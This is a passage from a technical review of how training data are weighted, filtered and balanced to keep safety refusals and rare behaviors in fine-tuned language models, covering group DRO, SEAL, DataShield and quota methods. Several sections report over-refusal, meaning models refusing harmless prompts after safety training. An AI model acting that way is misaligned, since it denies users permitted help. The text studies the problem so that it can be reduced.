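| Safety examples | Relative to ordinary data | Llama 7B, safe replies | Llama 7B, penalty | Llama 13B, safe replies | Llama 13B, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 14 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 500 | 2.5% | 27 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 300 | 1.5% | 50 | 4 | 16 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 80 | 5 | 75 | 6 |

With the penalty, safety examples equal to 0.5% of the ordinary data were nearly enough, but with the same amount of ordinary safe replies, the model still gave harmful responses to about 15% of the requests. The 0.5% figure therefore depends on the loss function, and a developer who simply adds refusals shouldn't rely on it.

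With 100 safe replies, the smaller model's failures were also concentrated in one of the four test sets, which accounted for 70 of its 80 harmful responses. A share of safe replies that is adequate overall can still be too small for one kind of harm.

None of these tests used jailbreaks, and training a model to resist them may take far more examples. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) tested a seven-billion-parameter model on both plain and adversarial requests and found that adding more of the paper's synthetic safety data kept improving safety without reducing general ability.

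### The cost in over-refusal

Added safety data can be expensive for users with harmless requests. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, turned harmful prompts into templates and filled the blanks with either harmful or harmless terms, in dozens of languages. This gave them pairs of prompts with nearly the same wording. They fine-tuned several models for one pass on refusals, answers to harmless prompts and general instructions, then applied preference training:

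| Model | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts: before | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Harmless prompts refused: before | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 23.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |

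The same recipe made Olmo refuse ten times as many harmless prompts but made the newer Apertus model refuse fewer. Models that started with little over-refusal had the most room to get worse. Fine-tuning also reduced Olmo's score on school mathematics from 83.0 to 75.6 and Llama's from 84.0 to 67.9. The researchers suspect that the quality of their general instructions was partly responsible.

The exact increase in over-refusal is uncertain. Human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, so some of the refusals may have been reasonable. The direction of the change also depends on the test. Olmo's refusal rate on OR-Bench, a separate over-refusal test, fell from 52.5% to 26.4% after fine-tuning, the opposite of the result in the table. Preference training then raised it to 49.8%.

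Refusal examples aren't the only cause of over-refusal. Lu and colleagues found that models trained with the penalty became over-cautious as they became safer, even though they had never seen a refusal during fine-tuning. These models' results lay on the same curve as those of models trained on safe replies. This shows that a model can learn to over-refuse without refusals in its fine-tuning data, but it doesn't establish the researchers' broader conclusion that such refusals don't cause over-refusal.

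Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones is a common remedy, and *Tulu 3* reports that it helped. But when Lu and colleagues had another model write and answer 3,335 harmless prompts containing words from their 1,000 harmful ones, the model trained on them was less safe. When they strengthened the penalty to compensate, the trained model began answering in languages other than English. They used more than three harmless prompts for every harmful one, which may have been too many, and the model that wrote the answers had no safety training.

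### Learning the weights

A developer who doesn't know which examples deserve more weight can try to learn the weights. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, set this up as a two-level problem. The fine-tuning data contain examples z₁ … z_N, and a separate reference set contains safe examples s₁ … s_M. SEAL looks for weights σ that

minimize (1/M) · Σᵢ ℓ(θ*(σ); sᵢ)

where θ*(σ) is the model that results from fine-tuning with those weights:

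θ*(σ) minimizes (1/N) · Σⱼ σⱼ · ℓ(θ; zⱼ)

The lower level trains the model on the task, while the upper level scores the trained model only by its loss on the safe examples. The score is still an average loss, but ordinary tasks can't outweigh safety in it if the reference set consists of safety examples.

Solving this exactly would mean fine-tuning a new model for every set of weights. SEAL instead trains two copies of the model at once, one on the weighted task data and the other on the task data and the safe examples. If the second copy has a higher loss on example zⱼ, fitting that example probably conflicts with staying safe, so SEAL lowers its weight. For instance, a loss of 1.4 on the second copy and 0.9 on the first would lower the weight, while equal losses would leave it unchanged.

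Two copies take a lot of memory, so most of the experiments used a version with only the second copy. This version assumes that a large model could fit every example almost perfectly whatever the weights, and under that condition the weights stop mattering. SEAL can still have an effect because it ranks the examples by weight and discards the lowest, which is a form of subsampling. The final training run then uses the remaining examples without weights.

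In the main test, about a fifth of the fine-tuning data came from a collection of attempts to make models misbehave. SEAL kept 80% of the examples. GPT-4 then compared each model's responses to harmful requests with those of a model trained on all the data. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, GPT-4 preferred the responses of the SEAL-trained version 69.3% of the time, compared with 56.3% for random selection and 64.5% for adding safety examples equal to about 2% to 3% of the data. Combining SEAL with the added examples raised the rate to 77.3%. These rates are based on preferences between pairs of responses, so they don't measure how often either model gave a dangerous answer.

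Random selection, which takes much less computation, sometimes did as well as SEAL. On another model, training on a random 20% of the data improved safety by 15.2 points, while training on a SEAL-selected 20% improved it by 14.2 to 14.5 points. SEAL did better when keeping 80% of the data, improving safety by 15.7 to 19.1 points, compared with 5.0 for random selection. Most of the improvement at 20% probably came from training on less data.

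SEAL also did little when the fine-tuning data were harmless. When it selected 90% of such a dataset, its win rate on harmful requests was 52.6%, slightly below the 53.5% for random selection, though Shen and colleagues found a small gain when they averaged results across three test sets.

### Removing ordinary data that weakens safety

Two later methods address the harmless case directly. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is designed to protect companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. It estimates how strongly each example would push the model's internal activations toward complying with requests, and removes the examples with the highest scores.

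The researchers took 10,000 examples from each of two ordinary instruction datasets and removed 20%. The table gives the share of harmful requests in one test set that received a harmful answer:

| Model and dataset | Original model | All data | SEAL | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 42.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 53.8% | 47.0% |
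| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 16.3% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 66.8% | 60.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 43.8% | 26.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Dolly | 9.5% | 78.5% | 55.3% | 51.3% |

DataShield beat SEAL in every case but never fully restored the original model's safety. The comparison doesn't include removing a random 20% of the data. But another filter that removed the same amount reduced Llama 3.1's harmful answers on Alpaca only to 58.3%, so a smaller dataset can't easily explain the whole effect.

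Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, apply the idea to a full post-training mixture. Their score resembles an influence score with the purpose reversed: the reference set contains unsafe responses, and the filter removes the training examples that would do most to encourage them. They removed 20% of Tulu 3 and trained four models on the rest. The attack in the table adds an optimized string of text to each harmful request:

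| Model | Successful attacks: all data | Random 80% | Filtered 80% | Over-refusal: all data | Filtered 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 37.0% | 65.3% | 65.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 30.3% | 70.9% | 67.1% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 41.3% | 49.5% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 7.0% | 68.6% | 66.5% |

Attacks succeeded less often against all four models, and over-refusal changed little. The gains were smaller against a second attack, which spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation. Against Qwen, that attack's success rate fell from 43.0% to 36.3%.

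The filter also removed about 40% of the examples in Tulu 3's two largest safety collections, twice its overall rate, which reduced their combined share of the data from 10.6% to about 8%. The models therefore became harder to attack even though they were trained on less safety data, both in absolute terms and as a share of the total. The kind of refusals the filter kept may help explain this. In one pair of examples that Reddy and colleagues print, the filter removed a stock refusal and kept one that suggested a legal alternative. This fits the earlier evidence that tailored responses last longer, but a single pair can't show that the filter generally favors them.

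Reweighting helps when a model hasn't learned enough from rare examples, whereas the two filters limit the damage from common ones. Neither paper tested whether its filter preserves honesty, and Reddy and colleagues list sycophancy among the behaviors they did not test.

### When is a larger share enough?

Raising a group's share adds no new information about it. If a developer has E distinct examples of a group and gives them a share q of a training run with T examples, the model trains on each one an average of

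q · T / E

times. With 100 refusals in a run of 20,000 examples, a 0.5% share means one pass over each refusal. A 10% share means 20 passes. To reach 10% without repetition, the developer would need 2,000 refusals.

Giving rare data a larger share of training is most likely to be enough when the model already has the underlying ability and the developer has many distinct examples. Refusals of plain harmful requests often meet both conditions. Guo and colleagues could restore refusals with ten examples because the model had previously learned to refuse. A language the model barely knows meets neither condition, since repeating a small collection of text can't teach the model vocabulary or facts that the collection lacks.

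Repetition would presumably also strengthen superficial patterns, such as the link Kim and Kim's model learned between the word "shoot" and refusing. Over-refusal was minor early in Lu and colleagues' training runs and grew as training continued on the same data.

Training on more of a good data mixture doesn't necessarily improve honesty either. When Tulu was trained on larger samples of its fine-tuning mixture, most scores improved, but TruthfulQA scores fell. Each group of data kept the same share of the mixture, so the decline came with more data rather than a changed balance. Upweighting would help only if the mixture contained suitable examples of correcting false beliefs or resisting pressure.

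A developer can look for the point where extra weight stops helping by raising the share of refusal examples in steps and testing each model on new harmful requests and their harmless counterparts. If the loss on the training refusals keeps falling but the rate of unsafe answers to new requests stays the same, the model is memorizing, and further improvement has to come from new examples.

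## Does training for the worst-off group work?

With reweighting, the developer has to guess how much extra weight a neglected group needs. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) instead adjusts the weights during training, raising them for whichever group currently has the highest loss. It has greatly improved classifiers' performance on the groups they handled worst. In the main experiment on refusals, a method built partly on group DRO made safety training more durable. But when a group's loss is high for some reason other than neglect, group DRO can make a model worse, even for the worst-off group.

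### How the weights adapt

Let Lₖ(θ) be the average loss of group k for a model with parameters θ. Group DRO looks for the parameters that

minimize maxₖ Lₖ(θ)

The worst-group loss is the largest Lₖ. A model with a low worst-group loss also has a low loss on any mixture of the groups, because an average can't be higher than the largest value in it.

A direct way to pursue this goal is to train only on the examples with the highest losses. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019), by Oren and colleagues, did roughly this, after sorting text into topics. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that this approach could be unstable and replaced it with weights that change gradually. Every group starts with the same weight qₖ. At each step, the algorithm multiplies the weight by a factor that grows with the group's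 loss, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1:

qₖ ← qₖ · exp(s · Lₖ) / Σⱼ qⱼ · exp(s · Lⱼ)

Here s is a step size. The model then takes an ordinary gradient step on the weighted loss, Σₖ qₖ · Lₖ.

Suppose two groups have equal weights and losses of 1 and 3, and the step size is 0.5. The multipliers are exp(0.5) = 1.65 and exp(1.5) = 4.48. Multiplying each group's weight by its multiplier and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives new weights of 0.27 and 0.73, so the second group counts nearly three times as much as the first. If the extra training lowers the second group's loss, the weights move apart more slowly, and ideally the two losses end up equal.

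If the second group's loss cannot fall, the gap between the weights keeps growing. With losses fixed at 1 and 3, the second weight passes 0.99 after five steps, and the model practically stops training on the first group. A smaller step size only delays this, to about 2,300 steps at a step size of 0.001.

### Why group DRO needs regularization

A model that fits every training example has a loss near zero on every group, so group DRO has almost no differences in loss to correct. Fixed weights lose their effect for the same reason. Sagawa and colleagues showed this with a classifier that told blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up less than 1% of the training images. After training to a near-perfect fit, ordinary training and group DRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on new photographs. When they stopped training early, group DRO reached 88.3%, while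 ordinary training fell to 25.0%.

Early stopping is a form of regularization that keeps the model from fitting every training example. Under ordinary training, the examples it gets wrong are mostly from the rare group, because errors there add little to the average loss.

The researchers also tested balanced sampling, which draws examples from every group equally often. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new examples, with the best settings they found for each method:

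| Task | Smallest group's share | Average loss | Balanced sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling waterbirds from landbirds | 1.2% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair color | 0.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | 0.7% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points compared with ordinary training. Balanced sampling achieved most of the gain on the two image tasks, but on the sentence task it did worse than ordinary training, apparently because the model fit the rarest group at the expense of the others.

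Sometimes no fixed group weights can match group DRO. Suppose training can produce three models, whose losses on two groups are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). Group DRO selects the third because it has the lowest worst-group loss. With any fixed weights, the third model has a weighted loss of 0.6 and at least one of the others has 0.5 or less, so the third is never selected. Sagawa and colleagues give a similar example. They also prove that suitable weights exist when the loss is convex (shaped like a single bowl), but finding them requires solving the worst-group problem.

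Small groups have a further problem, because a model can do well on their training examples and badly on new ones. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues add a correction to each group's loss before comparing them:

Lₖ + C / √nₖ

where nₖ is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant. With 100 refusals and 10,000 ordinary examples, the correction would be C/10 for refusals and C/100 for the rest. On the bird task, it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. The developer has to tune C, since too large a value hurts the big groups.

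As with fixed weights, fitting the training data perfectly is more likely to undermine group DRO in repeated fine-tuning on a small set of refusals than in pretraining.

### When a high loss does not mean neglect

Some loss is irreducible, meaning that even a perfect predictor would have it. The best possible prediction for a fair coin flip gives each side a probability of 0.5, so the average loss on a record of coin flips is at least 0.69 per flip, however long the model trains. Arbitrary names, random numbers, typing errors and garbled text raise the irreducible loss of real data in the same way. A group with a lot of such text behaves like the second group in the example above and can receive nearly all the weight without improving.

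Oren and colleagues therefore compared each topic's loss with that of a very simple model, which predicts each word from the one before it. *DoReMi* (2023), a method for choosing pretraining mixtures, uses a full language model as the reference and applies group DRO to the excess loss:

excessₖ = Lₖ(θ) − Lₖ(reference)

Suppose the reference model has losses of 0.6 and 2.9 on the two groups from the example. The excess losses are 0.4 and 0.1, and one step of the algorithm gives weights of 0.54 and 0.46. The first group now gets more weight, even though its loss is only a third of the second group's. DoReMi runs this procedure on a small proxy model, then uses the resulting weights as the data mixture for a larger one.

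RegMix, a later method published in 2024, fits a regression to many small training runs, much as the Olmo 3 team did. It matched or exceeded DoReMi's results with about a tenth of the computation. That comparison was of overall performance, so it doesn't show which method is better for the worst-off domain.

The usefulness of excess loss also depends on how well the reference model learned each group. If the reference model also learned refusals poorly, its loss on them would be high, so the excess would look small and group DRO would give refusals little extra weight.

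The clearest failure of plain group DRO comes from speech recognition. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) trained two speech models on several sets of six languages. The models' loss tends to be higher for longer recordings. In one set, the Spanish recordings were long, so group DRO gave Spanish a large weight even though it was among the languages the model recognized best. Across 14 settings, group DRO raised the worst language's error rate in seven and the average error rate in all 14.

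The researchers made two changes. They gave every language batches of about the same total duration, and they divided each group's loss by its current weight plus a constant α:

qₖ ← qₖ · exp(s · Lₖ / (qₖ + α)), rescaled to add up to 1

The update now boosts a group's weight less when that weight is already large. With losses fixed at 1 and 3, a step size of 0.5 and α = 0.1, the weights settle at 0.2 and 0.8 instead of approaching 0 and 1.

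This version lowered the worst language's error rate in all 14 settings. The largest improvement was in a set where Cantonese did worst. The share of Cantonese characters the model got wrong fell from 97.2% to 51.4%, whereas plain group DRO had raised it to 102.9%. (The rate can exceed 100% because a model can insert extra characters.) The smoothing was essential. When Bartelds and colleagues removed it in another set, one model's average error rate rose from 24.3% to 97.9%.

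Losses are hard to compare across languages too. In the Gamayun team's trial, perplexity was much lower in "Te", the low-resource language, than in English. Group DRO based on those losses would have given English more weight than "Te". The loss per token depends partly on how the tokenizer splits each language, so a low loss doesn't mean that the model handles the language well.

Refusals have the opposite problem, because their loss can stay low even when the model stops refusing. In the earlier example of a 200-token refusal, the average loss rose by only 0.0055 although the model became much more likely to comply. At a step size of 0.5, group DRO would respond to that rise by increasing the refusals' weight by only about 0.3%, unless the developer gave it the loss on the opening tokens or a measured refusal rate. Both points about text are inferences from the formula, and none of these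 studies tested them.

### Protecting the refusals that models forget first

Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, apply group DRO within the safety data itself. They found that fine-tuning makes a model forget some safety examples much more readily than others. To identify the easily forgotten examples, they fine-tuned a safety-trained model on ordinary instructions mixed with 10% harmful examples. During this fine-tuning, they repeatedly checked how the model answered each request in its safety data. They put any request whose answer turned from safe to harmful at least once in a "vulnerable" group and the rest in an "invulnerable" one.

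The vulnerable group was the smaller of the two. It included many of the same examples regardless of which task the model learned or how much harmful data the researchers added. The loss on these examples also rose more sharply when the model's parameters changed, which fits the earlier picture of refusals lying in a steep valley.

In the second stage, a new model trains on 2,000 safety examples from the two groups. Group DRO sets the probability of drawing from each group, so the model trains more often on whichever group is doing worse. The method also shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that raises that group's loss fastest, and trains the model to answer safely despite the shift. The loss for group k is

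(1 − λ) · Lₖ(θ) + λ · Lₖ(θ + εₖ)

where εₖ is the shift and λ rises from 0 to 1 during training. The whole procedure takes about one and a half times as much computation as ordinary safety training.

The researchers then fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama model to classify the sentiment of movie reviews. After fine-tuning on entirely harmless data, a model with ordinary safety training gave harmful outputs to 23.1% of harmful requests, compared with 12.4% for the model trained with the new method. The model with ordinary safety training classified 91.8% of reviews correctly, compared with 90.6% for the other model. When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the new method reduced harmful outputs from 32.9% to 20.0%.

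The gain depended on the task. With general instructions, which are closer to what most developers use to train an assistant, harmful outputs fell only from 30.5% to 27.1%. The groups seem to transfer between models, since groups identified with Llama also reduced a Qwen model's harmful outputs from 33.1% to 22.1%.

How much of this comes from group DRO? The researchers changed parts of the method and repeated the movie-review test with 10% harmful data:

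| Safety training | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% |
| Full method | 20.0% |
| Full method, with 10% of examples swapped between groups | 21.1% |
| No groups | 26.4% |
| Fixed sampling, with more weight on the smaller group | 28.6% |
| Vulnerable examples only | 29.3% |
| Invulnerable examples only | 34.0% |

Without the groups, the method lost about half its advantage over ordinary training. The other half presumably comes from the parameter shifts. Booster, a competing defense without groups, reached 14.5% after harmless fine-tuning. With 1,000 test requests, the difference between that and 12.4% could easily be chance.

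Adaptive sampling seems to have mattered in the main comparison, since fixed sampling did worse than using no groups. But the paper doesn't report how much results varied between training runs, and Chen and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, so part of the improvement could come from the model refusing more requests of every kind. The experiment also balances two kinds of safety example against each other, so it doesn't test whether group DRO can protect a few refusals in a large pool of mathematics and code, the situation that selection by average loss creates.

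### Is balanced sampling enough?

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026), an audit of safety filters for image generators, found little benefit from the worst-group objective itself. The audit used a language model to rewrite thousands of prompts from standard American English into five other varieties of English. One filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard English and 43.8% of the same prompts in Chicano English. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 30.0% of harmful prompts in standard English but 25.4% in Jamaican English.

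To test whether scarce training data could cause such gaps, the researchers trained a small classifier on mixtures with different shares of standard English. They defined 12 groups, one for harmful and one for harmless prompts in each variety. With only standard English in the training data, average accuracy was 95.0% and worst-group accuracy was 68.2%. When other varieties made up 1% of the data, worst-group accuracy was at least 99.5% with every training method.

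The methods differed only when standard English made up 99.5% of the data, which left the classifier with about 20 prompts in all the other varieties combined. Worst-group accuracy was then 84.6% with average loss, 90.8% with balanced sampling and 91.5% with group DRO. Kim and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from balanced exposure to the dialects. However, the standard deviation across ten seeds was between 17 and 20 points for each method, so even the 6-point gain from balanced sampling could be chance.

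The audit may differ from the earlier experiments because its groups were about equally easy. The classifier could learn each dialect from a handful of examples, so the worst-group objective had little to correct. Real dialects might be harder than these machine-written ones. In the sentence task that Sagawa and colleagues used, the model did better on some groups than others even when it saw them equally often, and group DRO could adjust for that. It therefore makes sense to try balanced sampling first, then group DRO if some groups still lag behind.

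### Noisy losses in reinforcement learning and distillation

In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) use group DRO to decide which mathematics problems a model should practice. They group the problems by how often the model has recently solved them, and update the groups as it improves. This needs no labels, but it needs an automatic way to check the answers, which is easier to get for algebra than for honesty.

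They also calculate the weights from a smoothed average of recent losses. In the standard algorithm, every past loss permanently affects the weight. With the smoothed version, constant losses of 1 and 3 would keep the weights near 0.27 and 0.73. In a small study, worst-group accuracy was 33.9% with ordinary reinforcement learning, 37.7% with a plainer form of group DRO and 39.6% with the smoothed version. The plainer form ended up concentrating the weight on about 12 groups, while the smoothed version kept it spread across about 24.

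In the main experiments, the chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts rose from 50.7% to 55.7% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. It rose from 56.3% to 63.7% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 62.0% to 67.6% for one with 8 billion. These figures compare the best checkpoint of each run, which may overstate the performance of all the methods.

When losses are noisy, the group with the highest loss can change often. In *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate larger ones. Its three teachers covered mathematics, code and following instructions. With plain group DRO, the domain with the highest loss changed 52 times in 145 steps. When a few steps with extreme values were excluded, the gap between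 the worst domain and the next was usually smaller than the noise.

In the same run, the loss for code briefly rose to about 30 times its usual level. The weight for code rose from 0.30 to 0.56 and stayed high until the end, although code was no longer the worst domain. When the researchers used the raw losses, code eventually received the whole budget. Instruction following, which had fallen furthest from its own best level, got almost no protection.

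Their solution limits the effect of sudden spikes and ignores differences within the noise. It also redefines the worst-off domain as the one whose loss has risen most from its own lowest point:

hₖ = log(current lossₖ / lowest loss so farₖ)

This makes domains with different irreducible losses easier to compare, without requiring a reference model. But it misses behaviors the model never learned, because it only detects decline from a better past level. If a model never learned to refuse, its hₖ for refusals would stay near zero.

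The new method scored 26.7% on competition mathematics problems, against 23.9% for plain group DRO, and it did best on five of six benchmarks. The worst-domain rule contributed little to these gains. When Chen, Lin and colleagues removed it, the mathematics score fell by only half a point and one instruction-following score rose by a full point. These comparisons rely on single runs, but they suggest that handling the noise mattered at least as much as protecting the worst domain.

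### Hard, noisy and neglected examples

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that discarding the examples with the highest losses can greatly improve preference training, which suggests that a high loss does not always call for more training. They trained on one half of the response pairs, measured the loss on the other half, and repeated this with different splits. Then they kept only the 50% of pairs with the lowest losses, a method they call Selective DPO.

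A judge model compared the trained models' responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo. A Mistral model won 12.5% of comparisons when trained on all the data and 28.9% when trained on the easier half. For a Llama model, the win rate rose from 15.5% to 25.3%. Part of the gain came from longer answers, which judge models tend to rate higher, but the length-adjusted win rates also rose, by 12.0 points for Mistral and 6.7 for Llama. The main comparisons didn't include a safety test.

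These results are compatible with group DRO's successes because a loss can be high for different reasons. Dai and Zheng's formula splits the loss into a part due to limited capacity, a part due to scarce data, and a constant that no training removes. Group DRO responds to the sum of all three, but giving a group more weight mainly reduces the part due to scarce data. It can reduce the part due to limited capacity only by taking capacity from other groups.

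Gao and colleagues think capacity explains their result. The best share of the data to keep was 64% for a three-billion-parameter model and 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model, so the larger model could use harder examples. They also tested whether the difficult pairs were simply mislabeled. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% didn't help, but this is a weak test, since it would help only if most of those labels were wrong. The stronger evidence is that correcting the labels a separate model judged wrong raised the win rates by less than one point.

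Noise matters most for methods that have no groups. *Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) describes a variant of DRO that trains only on the examples with the largest losses in each batch, which will usually include any garbled text. Oren and colleagues warned that a worst-case objective over single sentences can make a model favor invalid sentences over valid ones. Averaging over a topic dilutes the effect of a few bad examples, which is a good reason to define groups by subject or behavior.

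A developer can tell the three cases apart by giving a group a larger share of the training data in a trial run and measuring the model's loss on new examples from that group. If the group was neglected, the loss should fall. If its data are noisy, the model may memorize the training examples without improving on new ones. If the material is too hard for the model, the loss should fall only when the developer repeats the trial with a larger model.

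Selective DPO can't make this distinction, because it measures each example's loss only after the model has trained on other data. Suppose a collection of 60,000 pairs contains ten that reward correcting a user's false premise. The half used for training would typically have about five of them, too few to teach the behavior, so the rest of the ten would probably have high losses and the filter would drop them as too difficult. Nobody has tested whether this happens. A developer who uses such a filter can check by counting how many examples of each behavior are in the discarded half.

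## Can quotas and coverage rules keep rare behaviors in the data?

If a selector discards most of the refusals, a developer can require it to keep some. Such a rule, called a coverage constraint, requires the selected data to contain set amounts of each group, or match a set mixture, regardless of how the selector scores the examples. Unlike group DRO, a fixed quota doesn't respond to losses, so a noisy group can't come to dominate training. But someone has to choose the groups and the amounts. Most tests of these rules have measured skills such as mathematics, and the few that measured refusals did not use a selector based on average loss.

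### Caps, floors and target mixtures

Let nₖ be the number of examples a selector takes from group k, out of a total budget of B. A cap sets a maximum, a floor sets a minimum, and a target mixture sets every group's share:

cap: nₖ ≤ cₖ

floor: nₖ ≥ fₖ

target mixture: nₖ / B = qₖ, or as close to it as possible

Suppose B is 1,000. A cap of 950 on mathematics frees 50 places, but code could fill them all. A floor of 50 on refusals reserves those places for refusals.

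A floor makes the average score worse. In the earlier example with room for only one candidate, the selector chose A, the compliant answer, over B, the refusal. A floor of one refusal would force it to choose B, which lowers the average loss by 0.0019 less than A does.

If the selector had room for two, it would take both, and A would still cause harm. A minimum quota for refusals helps prevent their neglect, but it doesn't determine which ordinary examples fill the other places. In Bach and colleagues' experiments, that choice alone greatly changed how often models gave unsafe answers.

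Caps can also act as floors if they add up to the total number of examples the selector must choose. For example, if a selector must choose 1,000 examples, with caps of 900 on mathematics, 80 on code and 20 on refusals, it has to take the maximum from every group.

### Quotas within each batch

PartitionSel, the method that Agrawal and colleagues built on GREATS, uses caps in this way. For each training batch, it looks for a subset and a set of non-negative weights wᵢ that maximize

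Σᵢ wᵢ · (⟨gᵢ, G⟩ + ½η · ‖gᵢ‖²) − ½η · ‖Σᵢ wᵢ · gᵢ‖²

As in GREATS, the inner product rewards examples that help the reference set, and the last term penalizes redundancy. The ‖gᵢ‖² term stops an example with a weight of 1 from being penalized for resembling itself.

The caps add up to the number of examples the method keeps from the batch. The method adds one example per round until it reaches that number, so every domain fills its quota.

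Agrawal and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 260,000 mathematics problems from 14 sources of very unequal size. Each batch had 128 problems, of which the model trained on half. They also ran GREATS separately within each domain, which applies the quotas but ignores overlap between domains:

| Selection | SAT | GSM8K | Mean of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 65.9% | 77.7% | 60.1% |
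| GREATS, no quotas | 67.3% | 78.9% | 62.4% |
| GREATS within each domain | 71.8% | 77.7% | 62.6% |
| PartitionSel | 75.5% | 76.7% | 63.6% |

Quotas alone raised GREATS's score by only 0.2 points, and choosing jointly across domains added another point. Most of PartitionSel's lead over GREATS came from the SAT questions. Without them, the lead shrinks to about 0.2 points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, PartitionSel did worse than random selection.

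In a second experiment, on four chemistry tasks, PartitionSel kept a quarter of each batch and averaged 0.66 on a text-overlap score, compared with 0.62 for both GREATS and random selection.

The quotas did prevent one kind of collapse, in which a single domain takes most of the weight. When the researchers ran DoReMi on the mathematics data, it gave 61% of the weight to one of eight domains. PartitionSel averaged 66.0% on three tests, compared with 61.3% for DoReMi.

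PartitionSel would do little for a rare behavior, however, because its quotas follow each domain's share of the batch. A domain that makes up 1% of the data is missing from about 28% of batches of 128 examples. When a batch contains one example from that domain, the domain's proportional share is half a place, so whether it gets a place depends on rounding.

### A balanced reference set is not enough

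One possible alternative to quotas is to put equal numbers of examples from every task in the reference set. Dai and colleagues tried this with LESS. They used seven benchmarks and a pool of reasoning problems, and fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the selected data. With a 10% budget, LESS averaged 44.4, slightly below the 44.9 for random selection.

This seems to happen because influence scores differ in scale across tasks. Scores for MMLU, the exam benchmark, were much higher on average than those for logic problems, although the pool had little to do with MMLU's subjects. LESS ranks candidates by their best task score, so it filled much of its budget with examples that seemed to help MMLU. The model still scored slightly lower on MMLU than with random selection.

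Answer length partly explains the differences in influence between benchmarks. Across six of the seven, influence was higher where the reference answers were shorter (a correlation of −0.77), and MMLU's are the shortest. But the instruction-following benchmark did not fit this pattern, and length explained little within any one benchmark.

BIDS, the method Dai and colleagues propose, makes two changes. First, it puts the scores on a common scale. If Aᵢⱼ is the influence of candidate i on reference example j, the normalized score is

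(Aᵢⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

where μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of all the candidates' scores for that reference example. Second, BIDS chooses one candidate at a time. Using the normalized scores, it picks the candidate with the largest value of

maxⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − average of Aⱼ over the examples already selected)

This favors a candidate that is strong where the current selection is weak.

Suppose the reference set has one knowledge question and one coding question, and the budget has room for two of three candidates. Across the whole pool, knowledge scores have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, while coding scores have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1:

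| Candidate | Knowledge, raw | Coding, raw | Knowledge, normalized | Coding, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 9 | 0.1 | 2.5 | −1.0 |
| C | 4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

LESS would select A and B, whose best raw scores are 10 and 9. After normalization, the gap to C is smaller, but A and B still have the highest scores. BIDS selects A first. B's largest margin over A is 2.5 − 3.0 = −0.5, while C's is 2.0 − 0.0 = 2.0, so BIDS selects C next.

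The results at a 10% budget were:

| Benchmark | Random | LESS | BIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (HumanEval) | 47.8 | 44.7 | 48.2 |
| Coding (MBPP) | 50.6 | 51.3 | 50.4 |
| Logic | 65.0 | 62.0 | 65.1 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 64.9 | 64.7 | 64.9 |
| Math (GSM-Plus) | 43.9 | 44.6 | 45.1 |
| Math (MATH) | 24.0 | 24.3 | 25.1 |
| Following instructions | 17.8 | 19.3 | 23.4 |
| Mean | 44.9 | 44.4 | 46.0 |

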